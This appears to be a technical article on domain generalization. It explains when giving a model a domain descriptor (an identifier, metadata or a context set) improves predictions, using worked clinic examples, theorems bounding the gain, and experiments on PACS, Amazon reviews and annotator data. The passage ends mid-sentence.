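# Giving a model the domain as an input: when it improves predictions in new domains and when it does not

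## What it means to give a model the domain as an input

Machine-learning models are often trained on data from several sources, such as hospitals, cameras or reviewers, and then have to make predictions for a source that was not in the training data. For example, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues argue in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) that a classifier that recognises diseases in magnetic resonance (MR) scans should read images from different hardware brands slightly differently, because MR images are not completely standardised. One way to make this possible is to give the classifier both the image and some information about the machine that produced it.

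Giving the model the scanner brand as a second input does not always improve its predictions. If the edge of an image reveals the brand and the centre shows the disease, a classifier that takes only the image can infer the brand and perform just as well as one that is also given it. The problem is harder when a hospital buys a scanner of a brand that is absent from the training data, because the model must then use information about the scanner that did not appear in training.

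### Domains, descriptors and three predictors

A *domain* is a source or setting with its own joint distribution of inputs x and labels y. Examples are hospitals and scanners in medical imaging, laboratories and experimental batches in biology, and countries and periods in economics. Many papers call a domain an "environment". A *held-out domain* is one whose labelled data were not used in training. Predicting well in a held-out domain is a form of out-of-distribution generalization. In *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning*, Arjovsky (2019) gives the example of a translation system that learns from United Nations documents and then has to translate the less formal sentences of ordinary users. He adds that nobody can solve this problem without assumptions, because nothing carries over if the new data are unrelated to the old. The three kinds of predictor below differ mainly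 in what they assume.

A *pooled model*, f(x), takes only the input x. Its developers merge the labelled data from all training domains and minimise the average error. The best such model predicts the most probable label for x across the mixture of domains.

A *conditioned model*, f(x, m), takes the input x together with a *domain descriptor* m. The descriptor may be a name or number for the domain (a domain identifier), recorded facts such as device, place or date (metadata), or a summary of other unlabelled inputs from the same domain (a context set). Training need not change otherwise. In *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe training with and without the descriptor as minimising average loss in the same way, except that each example in the conditioned version includes its domain's descriptor. Three of the examples here come from their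 work, and the MR example comes from Müller and colleagues.

| Task | Domain | Possible descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| Disease in an MR scan | Hardware brand | Other scans from the same brand |
| Sentiment of a sentence | One annotator | The annotator's age and other demographic facts |
| Star rating of a product review | One reviewer | Other texts by that reviewer, without their ratings |
| Object in an image | Visual style | A short phrase such as "a pencil sketch" |

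The descriptor usually contains less information than the domain itself. For example, two annotators of the same age and region may still judge the same item differently. Researchers therefore use an *oracle model*, f(x, d), which receives the true domain identifier d, to measure how much perfect knowledge of the domain would improve predictions.

An *invariant model*, f(r(x)), takes only x and first reduces it to features r(x) whose relation to the label is the same in every domain. Koyama and Yamaguchi state the requirement exactly in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (2020). In the notation used here it reads

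P(y | r(x), d) = P(y | r(x)) for every domain d.

Once r(x) is known, the domain gives no further information about the label. For photographs of animals, r(x) would keep the animal's appearance and drop the background, such as a meadow. An invariant model thus removes the information about the domain that a conditioned model adds.

### Covariate shift and posterior drift

Domains can differ in their inputs, in how labels depend on inputs, or in both. Under *covariate shift*, only the inputs differ. For example, PACS, a standard collection of test images, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven categories. A sketched giraffe shares little colour or texture with a photographed one, but "giraffe" is the right label for both. Knowing that the picture is a sketch is no reason to change the label.

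Under *posterior drift*, the best prediction for the same input differs between domains because the posterior, the probability of each label given the input, differs. In a sentiment dataset that Zhu and colleagues use, five annotators rated the sentence "Old people's appearance contains so much lived life." Two found it very positive, two somewhat positive and one very negative. A function that takes only the sentence as input gives the same prediction for every annotator, so it cannot match all five ratings.

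*Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) gives a medical example in which hospitals may apply different criteria when they diagnose pneumonia from a chest X-ray. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that two hospitals supply equally many X-rays that look alike, and that hospital A records pneumonia for 90% of them and hospital B for 20%. Over both hospitals the share is 55%, so the best pooled model predicts pneumonia every time. It is wrong on 10% of the cases from A and 80% of those from B, or 45% overall. A conditioned model, which receives the hospital as an input, predicts pneumonia for every case from A and none from B, and is wrong on 15% overall.

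If hospital B's share were 60% instead of 20%, knowing the hospital would no longer improve accuracy. The two hospitals would still differ, but pneumonia would be the best guess in both. That knowledge would improve the predicted probabilities without changing any predicted label. Knowing the domain therefore improves accuracy only when the domains differ enough to change a predicted label.

Both kinds of shift can occur together. For example, a scanner brand may alter both how the images look and how a given image relates to disease. Müller and colleagues intend their models for this situation, and they expect no advantage from context under covariate shift alone.

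### What is known about the new domain

How a model can respond to a held-out domain depends on what its users know about that domain when they need a prediction.

Sometimes the single input x is the only information available about a new domain. The model then has to predict from x alone, whatever it learned about domains during training. Slavutsky and Blei's own method works this way. It adds a separate offset for each training hospital to the output of a neural network that all hospitals share. The offset shifts all of that hospital's predictions up or down. The method treats the offsets as draws from a normal distribution around zero. A new hospital has no labels from which to estimate its offset, so the method uses that distribution instead. For yes-or-no labels and a symmetric link function, such as the logistic, the predicted label is then the same one that the shared network would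 give without an offset.

In other cases the users have a descriptor of the new domain, or a batch of unlabelled inputs from it. This setting suits a conditioned model, because its parameters stay fixed and only m changes from one domain to the next. Test-time adaptation, by contrast, often fine-tunes the model on the unlabelled inputs after deployment. Unsupervised domain adaptation uses them during training, and typically needs a separate model for each new domain.

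A few labelled examples from the new domain make the problem even easier, and most of transfer learning assumes that they exist. Giving a model the domain as an input is closely related to in-context learning, where a language model learns a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its parameters. Those examples are usually labelled, whereas the context set of a conditioned model has no labels. Theoretical work is narrowing this gap. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) points out that real prompts often lack labels, and treats in-context learning as a map from the distribution of the context's inputs to a prediction function, which is then applied to the query.

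Papers use the term "domain generalization" for more than one of these settings. *Context is All You Need* (Delanois, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses it for training without any data from the target domain, and classes the use of unlabelled test data as test-time adaptation. But the method in the work that founded the field depended on unlabelled test data.

### The origin in blood-cell sorting

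That work is *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011) by Blanchard, Lee and Scott. Their problem came from flow cytometry, a technique that measures several physical and chemical properties of each cell in a blood sample. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukaemia, specialists have to separate the lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell, from everything else. They do this by hand, plotting the cells two properties at a time and drawing lines or polygons around the ones they want.

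Here, each patient is a domain, each cell is an input, and the label is whether the cell is a lymphocyte. Cell measurements shift somewhat from patient to patient, so a boundary that works for one patient may misclassify another's cells. Across patients, though, lymphocytes tend to score low on one measure of light scatter and high on a surface marker named CD45. A laboratory also has the new patient's whole sample, thousands of unlabeled cells, before it has to classify any of them.

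Blanchard and colleagues therefore let the predictor depend on the distribution of the test inputs as well as on the cell in question. They wrote it as f(P_X, x), where P_X stands for the patient's cell cloud. This is f(x, m) with the input distribution as the descriptor. They built it with kernels, functions that measure similarity:

f(P_X, x) = Σ α_ij · y_ij · k_P(P_i, P_X) · k_X(x_ij, x)

The sum runs over every cell j of every training patient i. Each cell contributes its label y_ij (+1 or −1) multiplied by a learned weight α_ij, which is zero for most cells. The contribution is larger when the training cell resembles the new cell (k_X) and when the training patient's whole sample resembles the new patient's sample (k_P). To compare two samples, the method turns each into a single point by averaging a kernel function over all its cells, then measures the distance between the points.

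The idea works perfectly only if the input distribution determines the correct labelling rule, which means that two patients whose cells have the same distribution must need the same boundaries. The authors did not assume this in general, but they observed that hospital routine already relies on it, since the specialist labels the cells by looking only at the plots.

In their small experiment, they trained on 10 patients and tested on 25 others. The method misclassified 2.29% of the test patients' cells, compared with 2.32% for a pooled model. That difference of 0.03 percentage points is slight and comes from one split of 35 patients, and they called the study a proof of concept. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2017), a longer paper, extended the comparison to one synthetic and three real datasets and again reported an advantage over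 pooling.

The 2011 paper also sketched how to use a few labels for the new patient once they arrive. One can fit a function to these labels while penalising any departure from the function that the method originally predicted for that patient.

### The turn to invariance

Most later research dropped the second argument. Zhu and colleagues quote two widely read surveys, from 2022 and 2023, that define the aim of domain generalization as a function of x alone. They trace the change to the field's move after 2011 to computer vision datasets such as PACS, where one classifier can be right in every image style. Researchers there saw domain information as a nuisance and tried to remove it, although models simply trained on the pooled data proved hard to beat. *Domain Generalization via Text-Anchored Information Bottleneck* (Lyou, Choi and colleagues, 2026) still describes the task as learning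 representations that remain invariant to the environment, and uses language embeddings as the source of that invariance.

This is the right aim for some problems. Koyama and Yamaguchi want the lowest error in the worst environment that could occur, and they give a condition under which an invariant predictor achieves it. Roughly, each environment must have a possible variant in which the retained features contain everything useful about the label. For example, a photographer could reproduce the wind and light of an outdoor shot in a studio and put the dog in front of a green screen. The background of that picture gives no information about the label, so a predictor that ignores backgrounds loses nothing. But if every picture the model will ever be given shows an animal in its natural habitat, the background is always informative, and the same predictor discards useful evidence.

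Posterior drift is a more basic obstacle. When hospitals diagnose by different criteria, the label still depends on the hospital after a model has extracted everything medically relevant from the X-ray, because the image doesn't contain those criteria. Slavutsky and Blei point out that, in general, no representation of x alone can then satisfy the invariance equation.

Enforcing invariance can also do harm where there is little drift. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) tests this on one PACS split by raising the weight on invariance in steps from 0 to 10. A moderate weight improved accuracy in the target domain. At 10, a separate classifier could barely identify an image's domain from its features, as intended, but target accuracy collapsed because the features had lost much of the information that identified the object. In *Why Invariance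 is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) derive an upper limit on the performance of any predictor that uses only stable features. The limit applies only where, as they assume, the unstable features carry extra information about the label in every domain. They keep both kinds of feature and hide random parts of the input during training so that the model cannot rely on the unstable ones.

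Removing domain information and conditioning on it can also be combined. The 2017 paper by Blanchard and colleagues presents its method as a complement to techniques that make domains look alike and mentions a successful combination with one of them.

### Why a bare identifier is not enough

The simplest descriptor is a number, such as 1, 2 or 3 for three hospitals. A neural network can learn a separate row of values for each hospital and look up that row for each image. This works for the hospitals in the training data, but a new hospital 4 has no learned row, and its number doesn't indicate whether it resembles hospital 1 or hospital 3.

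In their 2011 experiment, Blanchard and colleagues also ran versions in which k_P, the similarity between patients, was 1 for two cells from the same patient and a constant τ for cells from different patients. With τ = 1 this is the pooled model. With τ = 0.5 a training patient's own cells count twice as much as other patients' cells, and the error on further cells from the training patients fell from 1.41% to 1.34%. A new patient differs from every training patient, so every similarity equals τ, and the rule is the same for all new patients whatever their blood looks like. On the 25 new patients the error was 2.36% with τ = 0.5, slightly worse than the pooled model's 2.32%, and 2.64% with τ = 0.01, which keeps the training patients almost separate. These differences are small, but the rule's inability to adapt to new patients follows from the algebra and does not depend on the data.

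A descriptor can help with a new domain only if its values mean the same thing across domains. An annotator aged 71 may be new to the model, but the training data probably included others of about that age, and the model can draw on them. But such information is often missing. Diaz and colleagues note that medical imaging datasets rarely include domain labels and that clinical metadata are often unreliable. Where metadata are lacking, Zhu and colleagues recommend unlabelled inputs as the natural substitute. These are easier to get, since any hospital that wants predictions has scans to predict on.

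## Deciding whether knowing the domain can improve the prediction

Collecting descriptors takes time and money, so developers need a way to judge beforehand whether a descriptor could improve predictions. It can do so only if the best prediction for some inputs differs between domains and the descriptor carries information about the domain that the input does not already contain. Zhu and colleagues work out how much accuracy can be gained from differences between domains, and Müller and colleagues add the second condition.

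### The lowest error each predictor can reach

Zhu and colleagues treat the training domains and the held-out domain as random draws from the same population of domains, such as all the hospitals that might use a classifier. A predictor's error is the probability that it gives the wrong label for a random input from a random domain.

Their theorems compare the lowest errors that are possible with different information, assuming unlimited training data. The best predictor always chooses the most probable label, so its chance of error on an input is one minus that label's probability. Averaged over inputs and domains, this gives

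R_pool = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X)]

R_desc = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X, M)]

R_oracle = E[1 − max_k P(Y = k | X, D)]

for a pooled model, a conditioned model with descriptor M, and an oracle model that receives the true domain D. The three errors always have the same order:

R_pool ≥ R_desc ≥ R_oracle.

The pooled error cannot be lower than both of the others, because a conditioned model can always ignore its descriptor and make the same predictions as the pooled model. The other inequality assumes that the descriptor adds nothing about the input or the label for a predictor that already has the true domain. An annotator's age meets this assumption because it is a fixed fact about the annotator. The date of each scan might not, because if a disease is more common in winter, the date helps predict the label even within a single hospital.

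Work on domain adaptation aims for R_oracle, and often has to assume something about how the target domain relates to the training domains. Zhu and colleagues aim for R_desc, which depends only on information users have when they need a prediction.

### An example with two clinics

Suppose that two clinics, A and B, see equally many patients. A test finding X is present in half of the patients at each clinic, and Y = 1 means that the patient has a certain disease. The invented probabilities of disease are:

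| | Finding absent (X = 0) | Finding present (X = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Clinic B | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Both clinics together | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The best pooled model predicts disease whenever the finding is present. It is wrong for 10% of patients without the finding and 40% of those with it, or 25% overall. A model that also receives the clinic differs only in predicting no disease for clinic B's patients with the finding. Among patients with the finding, its error rate is 10% at clinic A and 30% at clinic B, which brings its overall error rate to 15%.

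Knowing the clinic therefore lowers the overall error by 10 percentage points. The whole reduction comes from clinic B, where the error falls from 40% to 20%, while clinic A's stays at 10%.

### How large the gain can be

Theorem 1 of Zhu and colleagues gives a lower and an upper limit on the gain, R_pool − R_desc. It uses the *margin* γ(x, m), which is the probability of the most likely label given x and m minus the probability of the second most likely. If f_pool and f_desc are the best pooled and conditioned models, then

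E[γ(X, M) · 1{f_pool(X) ≠ f_desc(X, M)}] ≤ R_pool − R_desc ≤ P(f_pool(X) ≠ f_desc(X, M)).

The term 1{…} equals 1 where the two models predict different labels and 0 elsewhere. The descriptor affects accuracy only where the labels differ. There, the conditioned model predicts the most probable label and the pooled model predicts, at best, the second most probable, so the conditioned model's chance of being right is higher by at least the margin and at most 1.

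In the example, the two models disagree only about clinic B's patients with the finding, who make up a quarter of all patients. The margin for these patients is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so by the theorem the gain is between 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.25. The true gain is 0.10, the lower limit. The gain always equals the lower limit when there are two labels, because a pooled model that doesn't predict the most probable label must predict the other one. With five possible star ratings, the pooled model might predict the third or fourth most probable rating, and the gain could be larger than the lower limit.

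A descriptor therefore helps most when it often changes the predicted label and the new label is much more probable than the alternatives. Frequent changes add little accuracy if they occur only on inputs where two labels are almost equally likely.

Theorem 2 turns this into a guarantee for problems with posterior drift. It needs two numbers. The first, γ, is a margin that holds for every input and every descriptor. To obtain the second, take a random input and draw two descriptors independently from those that can accompany it; ε is a lower limit on the probability that the best labels under these two descriptors differ. Then

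R_pool − R_desc ≥ γ · ε / 2.

The proof compares how often two random descriptors have different best labels with how often the pooled model's label differs from a random descriptor's best label. For a given input, let π be the share of descriptors under which the pooled label is best. The pooled label then differs from a random descriptor's best label with probability 1 − π. Two random descriptors have different best labels with probability at most 1 − π², because their best labels match whenever the pooled label is best under both. Since 1 − π² = (1 + π)(1 − π) ≤ 2(1 − π), the pooled label differs from a random descriptor's best label at least half as often as two random descriptors' best labels differ from each other. Each time the pooled label is not the best one, it adds at least γ to the pooled model's loss.

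For the clinics, the smallest margin is 0.4. The best labels for two randomly drawn clinics differ half the time when the finding is present and never when it is absent, so ε is 0.25. The theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.4 × 0.25 / 2 = 0.05, which is half the true gain.

The guarantee can be much weaker than this, because the margin has to be at least γ everywhere. If the probability of disease without the finding were 0.49 in both clinics instead of 0.1, knowing the clinic would still lower the error by 0.10. But the smallest margin would be 0.02, so Theorem 2 would guarantee a reduction of only 0.0025. Theorem 1 avoids this weakness because it counts margins only where the descriptor changes the label.

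### When the probabilities differ but the labels do not

Suppose that when the finding is present, the probability of disease at clinic B is 0.6 instead of 0.3. Knowing the clinic then doesn't change any predicted label, as with the two hospitals earlier. The pooled and conditioned models are both wrong 17.5% of the time, and both limits in Theorem 1 are zero.

Only the probabilities improve. For patients with the finding, the conditioned model predicts a probability of 0.9 at clinic A and 0.6 at clinic B, while the pooled model predicts 0.75 at both. The mean squared error of the predicted probabilities falls from 0.1388 to 0.1275.

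Better probabilities matter if someone acts on them at a threshold other than 50%. For example, a doctor who treats patients only above a 70% probability of disease would treat everyone with the finding when using the pooled model, but only those at clinic A when using the conditioned model. Measuring only accuracy would miss this difference, so developers should choose a measure based on how users will act on the predictions.

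### When the descriptor is an imperfect guide to the domain

In practice, a descriptor rarely identifies the domain perfectly. Suppose that there are many clinics, half of them like A and half like B in the original table, and that a register lists each clinic's type correctly 90% of the time. The best model conditioned on the listed type follows the register and has an error of 18%, between the pooled 25% and the oracle's 15%. If the register were right only 60% of the time, patients with the finding at a clinic listed as type B would still be more likely than not to have the disease, so the register would change no predictions and the error would stay at 25%. The register improves accuracy only if it is right more than two thirds of the time.

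Zhu and colleagues also bound the remaining gap between a conditioned model and the oracle. Their Theorem 3 has the same form as Theorem 1, with margins that depend on the true domain. With the 90% register, the conditioned model predicts differently from the oracle for the 5% of patients who have the finding and attend a wrongly listed clinic. The average margin for these patients is 0.6, so the gap is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. Blanchard and colleagues had earlier shown that this gap cannot be negative and given a condition under which it is zero.

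These results are all averages over domains, and a descriptor that lowers the average error can still raise the error in a particular domain. If the register lists a type A clinic as type B, the conditioned model has an error of 50% for that clinic, while the pooled model has an error of 10%. Koyama and Yamaguchi judge a predictor by its error in the worst environment. By that standard the pooled model is better here, because its error is never above 40%. Whether the register is worth using therefore depends partly on whether users care about the average clinic or the worst one.

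### What the input already reveals

In the clinic example, the finding is equally common in both clinics, so the input contains no information about where a patient was tested. If the input also included a record with the clinic's logo, the pooled model could identify the clinic from the logo, just as a classifier can infer the scanner brand from the edge of an image, and it would reach 15% error without a descriptor. If the record instead had a weaker clue that indicated the right clinic in 90% of cases, the pooled error would be 18%, and an exact descriptor could lower it by only 3 percentage points.

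Müller and colleagues state this condition with *mutual information*. I(A; B | C) measures how much B reduces the uncertainty about A for someone who already has C, and it is zero exactly when B adds nothing. Their descriptor is a context set, S. They give three criteria:

- **Context informs about the label:** I(S; Y | X) > 0. Given the input, the context set adds information about the label.
- **Context informs about the domain:** I(D; S | X) > 0. Given the input, the context set adds information about which domain the input came from.
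- **Domain informs about the label:** I(Y; D | X) > 0. Given the input, the domain adds information about the label.

The criterion on context and label is the goal, since it describes the benefit itself. Their Theorem 2.1 relates it to the other two:

- (a) If the context adds nothing about the domain, it adds nothing about the label.
- (b) If the domain adds nothing about the label, the context adds nothing about it either.
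- (c) If the context identifies the domain with certainty and the domain adds information about the label, the context does so too.

Parts (a) and (b) hold because the context and the label are connected only through the domain. Scans of other patients may reveal which scanner a hospital uses, but they contain nothing else about this patient's disease. Information can only be lost along such a chain, so I(S; Y | X) cannot exceed either I(D; S | X) or I(Y; D | X). If either is zero, the context does not help predict the label. Part (c) covers the case where no information is lost. Müller and colleagues extend this part to contexts that identify the domain with some noise, provided, roughly, that the noise is less informative about the label than the domain is.

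Without such a condition, a context set can help identify the domain, and knowing the domain can help predict the label, yet the context set can still fail to improve the prediction. Müller and colleagues construct such a case from three domains. For illustration, suppose inputs in domains 1 and 2 are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and inputs in domain 3 between 1 and 3. Domains 1 and 2 follow different labelling rules below 1, and all three domains follow the same rule above 1. A context set can separate domain 3 from the others, but this doesn't improve the prediction because the rules agree wherever domain 3 has inputs. Knowing whether an input below 1 came from domain 1 or domain 2 would help, but no context set can separate these domains because their inputs have the same distribution.

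The two clinics have the same problem. Half of the patients at each clinic have the finding, so even thousands of unlabelled records would not show which clinic they came from. A context set would leave the error at 25%, while the clinic's name or a reliable fact about its test would reduce it to 15%. The blood-cell method of Blanchard and colleagues has the same limit because it also distinguishes domains only by their inputs.

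The criteria concern information, not accuracy. In the version of the example where clinic B's probability is 0.6, the clinic adds about 0.046 bits of information about the label, even though no predicted label changes. Müller and colleagues point out that improvements in cross-entropy, a measure of the quality of predicted probabilities, match their criteria if the models are optimal, and that improvements in accuracy do not. A developer who finds no improvement in accuracy therefore cannot conclude that the domain carries no information about the label.

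### Why covariate shift alone offers no gain

Under covariate shift, I(Y; D | X) is zero by definition. By part (b) of the theorem, context therefore cannot improve the prediction, however much the inputs differ between domains.

For accuracy, Zhu and colleagues need only a weaker condition, that one function of the input gives the best label in every domain, even if the probabilities differ. They call this function a *universal Bayes classifier*. The clinics with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 meet this condition, although they do not meet the definition of covariate shift. When the condition holds, R_pool equals R_desc.

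Zhu and colleagues use this result to explain why pooled models have been hard to beat on image datasets such as PACS. They cite a 2021 comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which no algorithm outperformed ordinary pooled training by more than 1%. The explanation is plausible, but such comparisons also mostly tested methods that predict from the input alone. Those tests could not have shown a benefit from giving the model a descriptor, even on data with strong posterior drift.

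The favourable case combines both kinds of shift, which Müller and colleagues call *source component shift*. They illustrate it with five overlapping groups of points. Within each group y rises with x, but groups further to the right lie lower, so a single line through all the points slopes downwards. This is Simpson's paradox, where a trend within every group reverses when the groups are merged. A single value of x identified its group in about 85% to 91% of cases, and 32 values from the same group identified it every time. The context could therefore add information about the group, and linear models with context predicted y much better than linear models without it.

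### The exception for limited models

In experiments, domain information sometimes improves predictions even where one classifier would be right in every domain. The theorems compare the best predictors of any form, but a real model can represent only some functions. If a pooled model is too simple to represent the best rule for all domains together, adding a domain descriptor can partly compensate.

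In an example from Zhu and colleagues, inputs in domain 1 are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and the label is positive above 1. Inputs in domain 2 lie between 4 and 6, and the label is positive above 5. The intervals don't overlap, so the domain can be determined from x, and the best pooled rule makes no errors. But a linear classifier that receives only x has a single threshold. If 60% of the data come from domain 1, the best threshold is 1. The classifier then labels everything in domain 2 as positive and is wrong on half of it, for an overall error of 20%.

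A linear classifier that also receives the domain number m can use the rule "positive if x − 4m + 3 is above zero". This rule sets the threshold at 1 for domain 1 and at 5 for domain 2, which reduces the error to zero. A pooled model without m would do just as well if its predicted label could change several times along the line.

Their Proposition 2 gives the general result for problems with a universal Bayes classifier. If the conditioned models include every pooled model as a special case, the best conditioned model is never worse than the best pooled model. As both kinds of model become flexible enough to represent any rule, their lowest errors converge.

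An observed gain is therefore not proof of posterior drift. Müller and colleagues give the same warning, using the example of a linear model fitted to a non-linear relation. They add that an informative descriptor may produce no gain if the conditioned model is too simple, or has too little training data, to make use of it.

The proposition also doesn't show that adding a descriptor is harmless in practice. It concerns the best model in a conditioned class, and training on a few domains may produce a different one. *Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) accepts that a pooled predictor can be suboptimal when a new domain follows a different rule, but warns against giving a classifier the style of each input. Style may not cause the label directly, and the classifier may learn a shortcut. For example, if most sketches in the training data showed horses, it might learn to favour "horse" for anything that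 looks like a sketch. The paper's method fits classifiers on the training domains and compares the distribution of styles in the unlabelled target data with that in each training domain, only to decide how much weight each training domain should have.

### A test on images with little drift

Zhu and colleagues tested the case without posterior drift on PACS, training on three image styles and testing on the fourth, with each style held out in turn. Large pre-trained networks from the CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3 families converted each image into a list of numerical features. A language model did the same for a short description of the style, such as "a pencil sketch". The researchers left these networks unchanged and trained only a linear classifier, either on the image features alone or on the image and description features together.

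The table gives the accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four held-out styles and for photographs alone.

| Image network | Average, pooled | Average, with description | Photographs, pooled | Photographs, with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP base, 32-pixel patches | 95.0 | 95.4 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| CLIP base, 16-pixel patches | 96.7 | 96.8 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| CLIP large | 98.6 | 98.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
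| DINOv2 small | 87.6 | 89.0 | 85.8 | 90.0 |
| DINOv2 base | 93.8 | 94.1 | 95.5 | 96.5 |
| DINOv2 large | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.4 | 97.4 |
| DINOv3 small | 91.7 | 93.3 | 94.3 | 97.5 |
| DINOv3 base | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.6 | 90.8 |
| DINOv3 large | 95.4 | 96.2 | 92.3 | 95.8 |

The description raised average accuracy from 87.6% to 89.0% with DINOv2 small but left it unchanged at 98.6% with CLIP large. Zhu and colleagues interpret the smaller gains with larger networks as evidence for Proposition 2, since a limited model should benefit more.

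The results fit that interpretation only loosely. In the DINOv3 family, the gain was larger for the base network than for the small one. The four styles also contributed very unevenly to the gain. About three quarters of the gain with DINOv2 small came from photographs, and with DINOv3 base the description helped greatly on photographs but slightly lowered accuracy on sketches and cartoons. The proposition also concerns making the classifier more flexible while its input stays the same, whereas this experiment kept the classifier linear and changed the image features. Better features raise the pooled accuracy too, and at 98.6% there is little left to gain.

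A linear classifier also limits what the description could do, because it scores each category by adding a contribution from the image to one from the description. All images in a held-out style have the same description, so the description raises or lowers a category's score by the same amount for each of them, like the shifting threshold in the two-interval example. Including the description during training can also change the weights the classifier learns for the image features, but the classifier still applies the same weights to photographs and sketches.

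Müller and colleagues also tested PACS, with art paintings as the held-out style. They gave the model a few other images in the same style as context. A classifier could identify the style from one image 99.72% of the time, so the context could add almost no information about the domain, and it did not improve predictions. In OfficeHome, a collection of pictures of everyday objects in several styles, the context did add information about the domain. A classifier identified the style in 86% of cases from one image and in 98% with four more. But even the true style did not help the model recognise the objects, so the context did not help either. Developers therefore need to check both conditions, because context may fail when the input already reveals the domain or when the domain has no bearing on the label.

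### A test on reviews with likely drift

Zhu and colleagues' experiment on predicting Amazon reviewers' star ratings is closer to the case in which the theory predicts a gain. Reviewers who write similar texts may rate products differently, so posterior drift is likely. The training data contained 245,502 reviews by 1,252 people, and the test data contained 100,050 reviews by 1,334 others. As the descriptor, Zhu and colleagues used 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings, and placed them after the review to be rated in the model's input.

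Over three training runs, average accuracy was 72.2 ± 1.1% for the pooled model and 73.4 ± 0.1% for the conditioned one. Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile, which measures how well the model serves people whose ratings it predicts poorly, rose from 55.1 ± 0.8% to 56.4 ± 0.8%. The 1.2-point gain in average accuracy is about as large as the variation between the pooled model's runs, so this comparison alone is weak evidence that conditioning helps.

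Further tests by Zhu and colleagues support the same conclusion. They kept two language models unchanged and trained small classifiers on their features, using the average of a reviewer's texts as the descriptor. Accuracy rose by between 0.2 and 1.1 points in all four combinations of language model and classifier. For one language model, the gain fell from 1.1 points with a linear classifier to 0.2 with a more flexible one, as expected if the descriptor was partly compensating for a limited classifier. For the other, the gain hardly changed, at 0.8 and 0.7 points.

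The gains could be small even if reviewers rate very differently, because the method depends on a link between how people write and how they rate. The model could not distinguish two reviewers who had the same style but different standards, just as it could not distinguish domains 1 and 2 in the three-domain example. Testing with the true reviewer identity could show whether the gains are small because the drift is weak or because the descriptor is weak, but only for reviewers with labelled data. Zhu and colleagues reported a far larger improvement in a different experiment, where the descriptor was a demographic profile of the annotator.

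## Choosing how to describe the domain

Developers can sometimes choose how to describe a domain, for example with an annotator's demographic profile or a reviewer's other texts. The choice matters most for new domains, because a descriptor that works well in the training domains may give the model no useful information about a new one.

### Three kinds of descriptor

| Descriptor | What it can convey about a new domain | What it requires | Main weakness |
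|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier with a learned vector | Nothing until labelled data arrive | A name for each domain | A new domain has no trained vector |
| Metadata | Which training domains share its recorded facts | Facts recorded in the same way everywhere | The facts may have little to do with how labels depend on inputs |
| Summary of a context set | How its inputs are distributed | A batch of unlabelled inputs | Domains with the same inputs look identical |

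In *You Are What You Annotate*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave every annotator a learned vector, like the row of values for each hospital described earlier. They added this vector to the text's representation inside BERT, a widely used language model. They ran two tests. In the first, the same annotators supplied the training and test labels. In the second, the researchers trained the model on labels from 70% of the annotators and tested it on labels from the remaining 30%. The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs, for the five datasets with more than 50 annotators.

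| Task | Known annotators, text only | Known annotators, with vector | New annotators, text only | New annotators, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive tweets | 75.1 | 75.7 | 74.9 | 73.9 |
| Emotion in online comments | 63.0 | 70.0 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| Which of two texts is funnier | 54.3 | 58.2 | 54.3 | 53.5 |
| Whether one text implies another | 40.8 | 44.2 | 40.8 | 40.3 |
| Sentiment of a sentence | 47.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 | 40.8 |

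The vectors raised accuracy on all five tasks for known annotators and lowered it on all five for new ones. Most of the losses were small, and Deng and colleagues describe them as minimal except on the sentiment task. Blanchard and colleagues confirmed in their longer paper that pooling also always beat kernels that only check whether two domains are identical.

Metadata can do better because a new domain may share metadata values with training domains. A magnet strength of 3 tesla, or a pair of map coordinates, places a new hospital close to some training hospitals and far from others. The name of a scanner manufacturer that doesn't appear in the training data can't do this, so it works like an identifier. Metadata can also separate domains whose inputs look the same, such as the two clinics.

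Unlike metadata, a summary of a context set requires only a record of which inputs belong together. It can also reveal differences that nobody thought to write down, such as a badly calibrated scanner. A developer can give the model both metadata and a summary.

### Turning a set of inputs into one vector

A context set may contain 20 reviews or 20,000 blood cells, but the model needs a descriptor of fixed length. The usual solution has three steps. A function φ first turns each input into a list of features. The features are then averaged over the set, one by one, and a second function ρ may transform the averages:

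h(S) = ρ( (1/n) · Σ φ(x_i) )

Here S is the context set and n is the number of inputs in it. Müller and colleagues call the part of the model that computes h(S) a *set encoder*. A second network makes the prediction from h(S) and the input x.

The order of the inputs has no effect, because a sum is the same in any order. This suits the problem, since the order in which a hospital stores its scans carries no information about the scanner. A network that received 20 scans in sequence would have to learn from data that their order doesn't matter. Dividing by n also keeps summaries of small and large sets comparable.

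Averaging the inputs themselves is simpler, but it can hide differences between domains. Suppose domain A contains the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and domain B contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both domains have an average of (0, 0), although the points lie on a rising line in A and a falling line in B. If φ also includes the product of the two coordinates, the average product is 1 in A and −1 in B, so the summary distinguishes the domains.

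Blanchard and colleagues built a synthetic test in which each domain was a tilted ellipse of points, and a point's label depended on which side of the long axis it lay. The domains differed in tilt but had the same average point, so the average could not reveal the tilt. Their method, which compared whole distributions, clearly outperformed pooling the data from all domains, which did no better than guessing.

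The example with A and B worked because someone chose the right product. A *kernel mean embedding*, the kind of summary used to compare patients' blood samples, avoids that choice by averaging a kernel function centred on each input:

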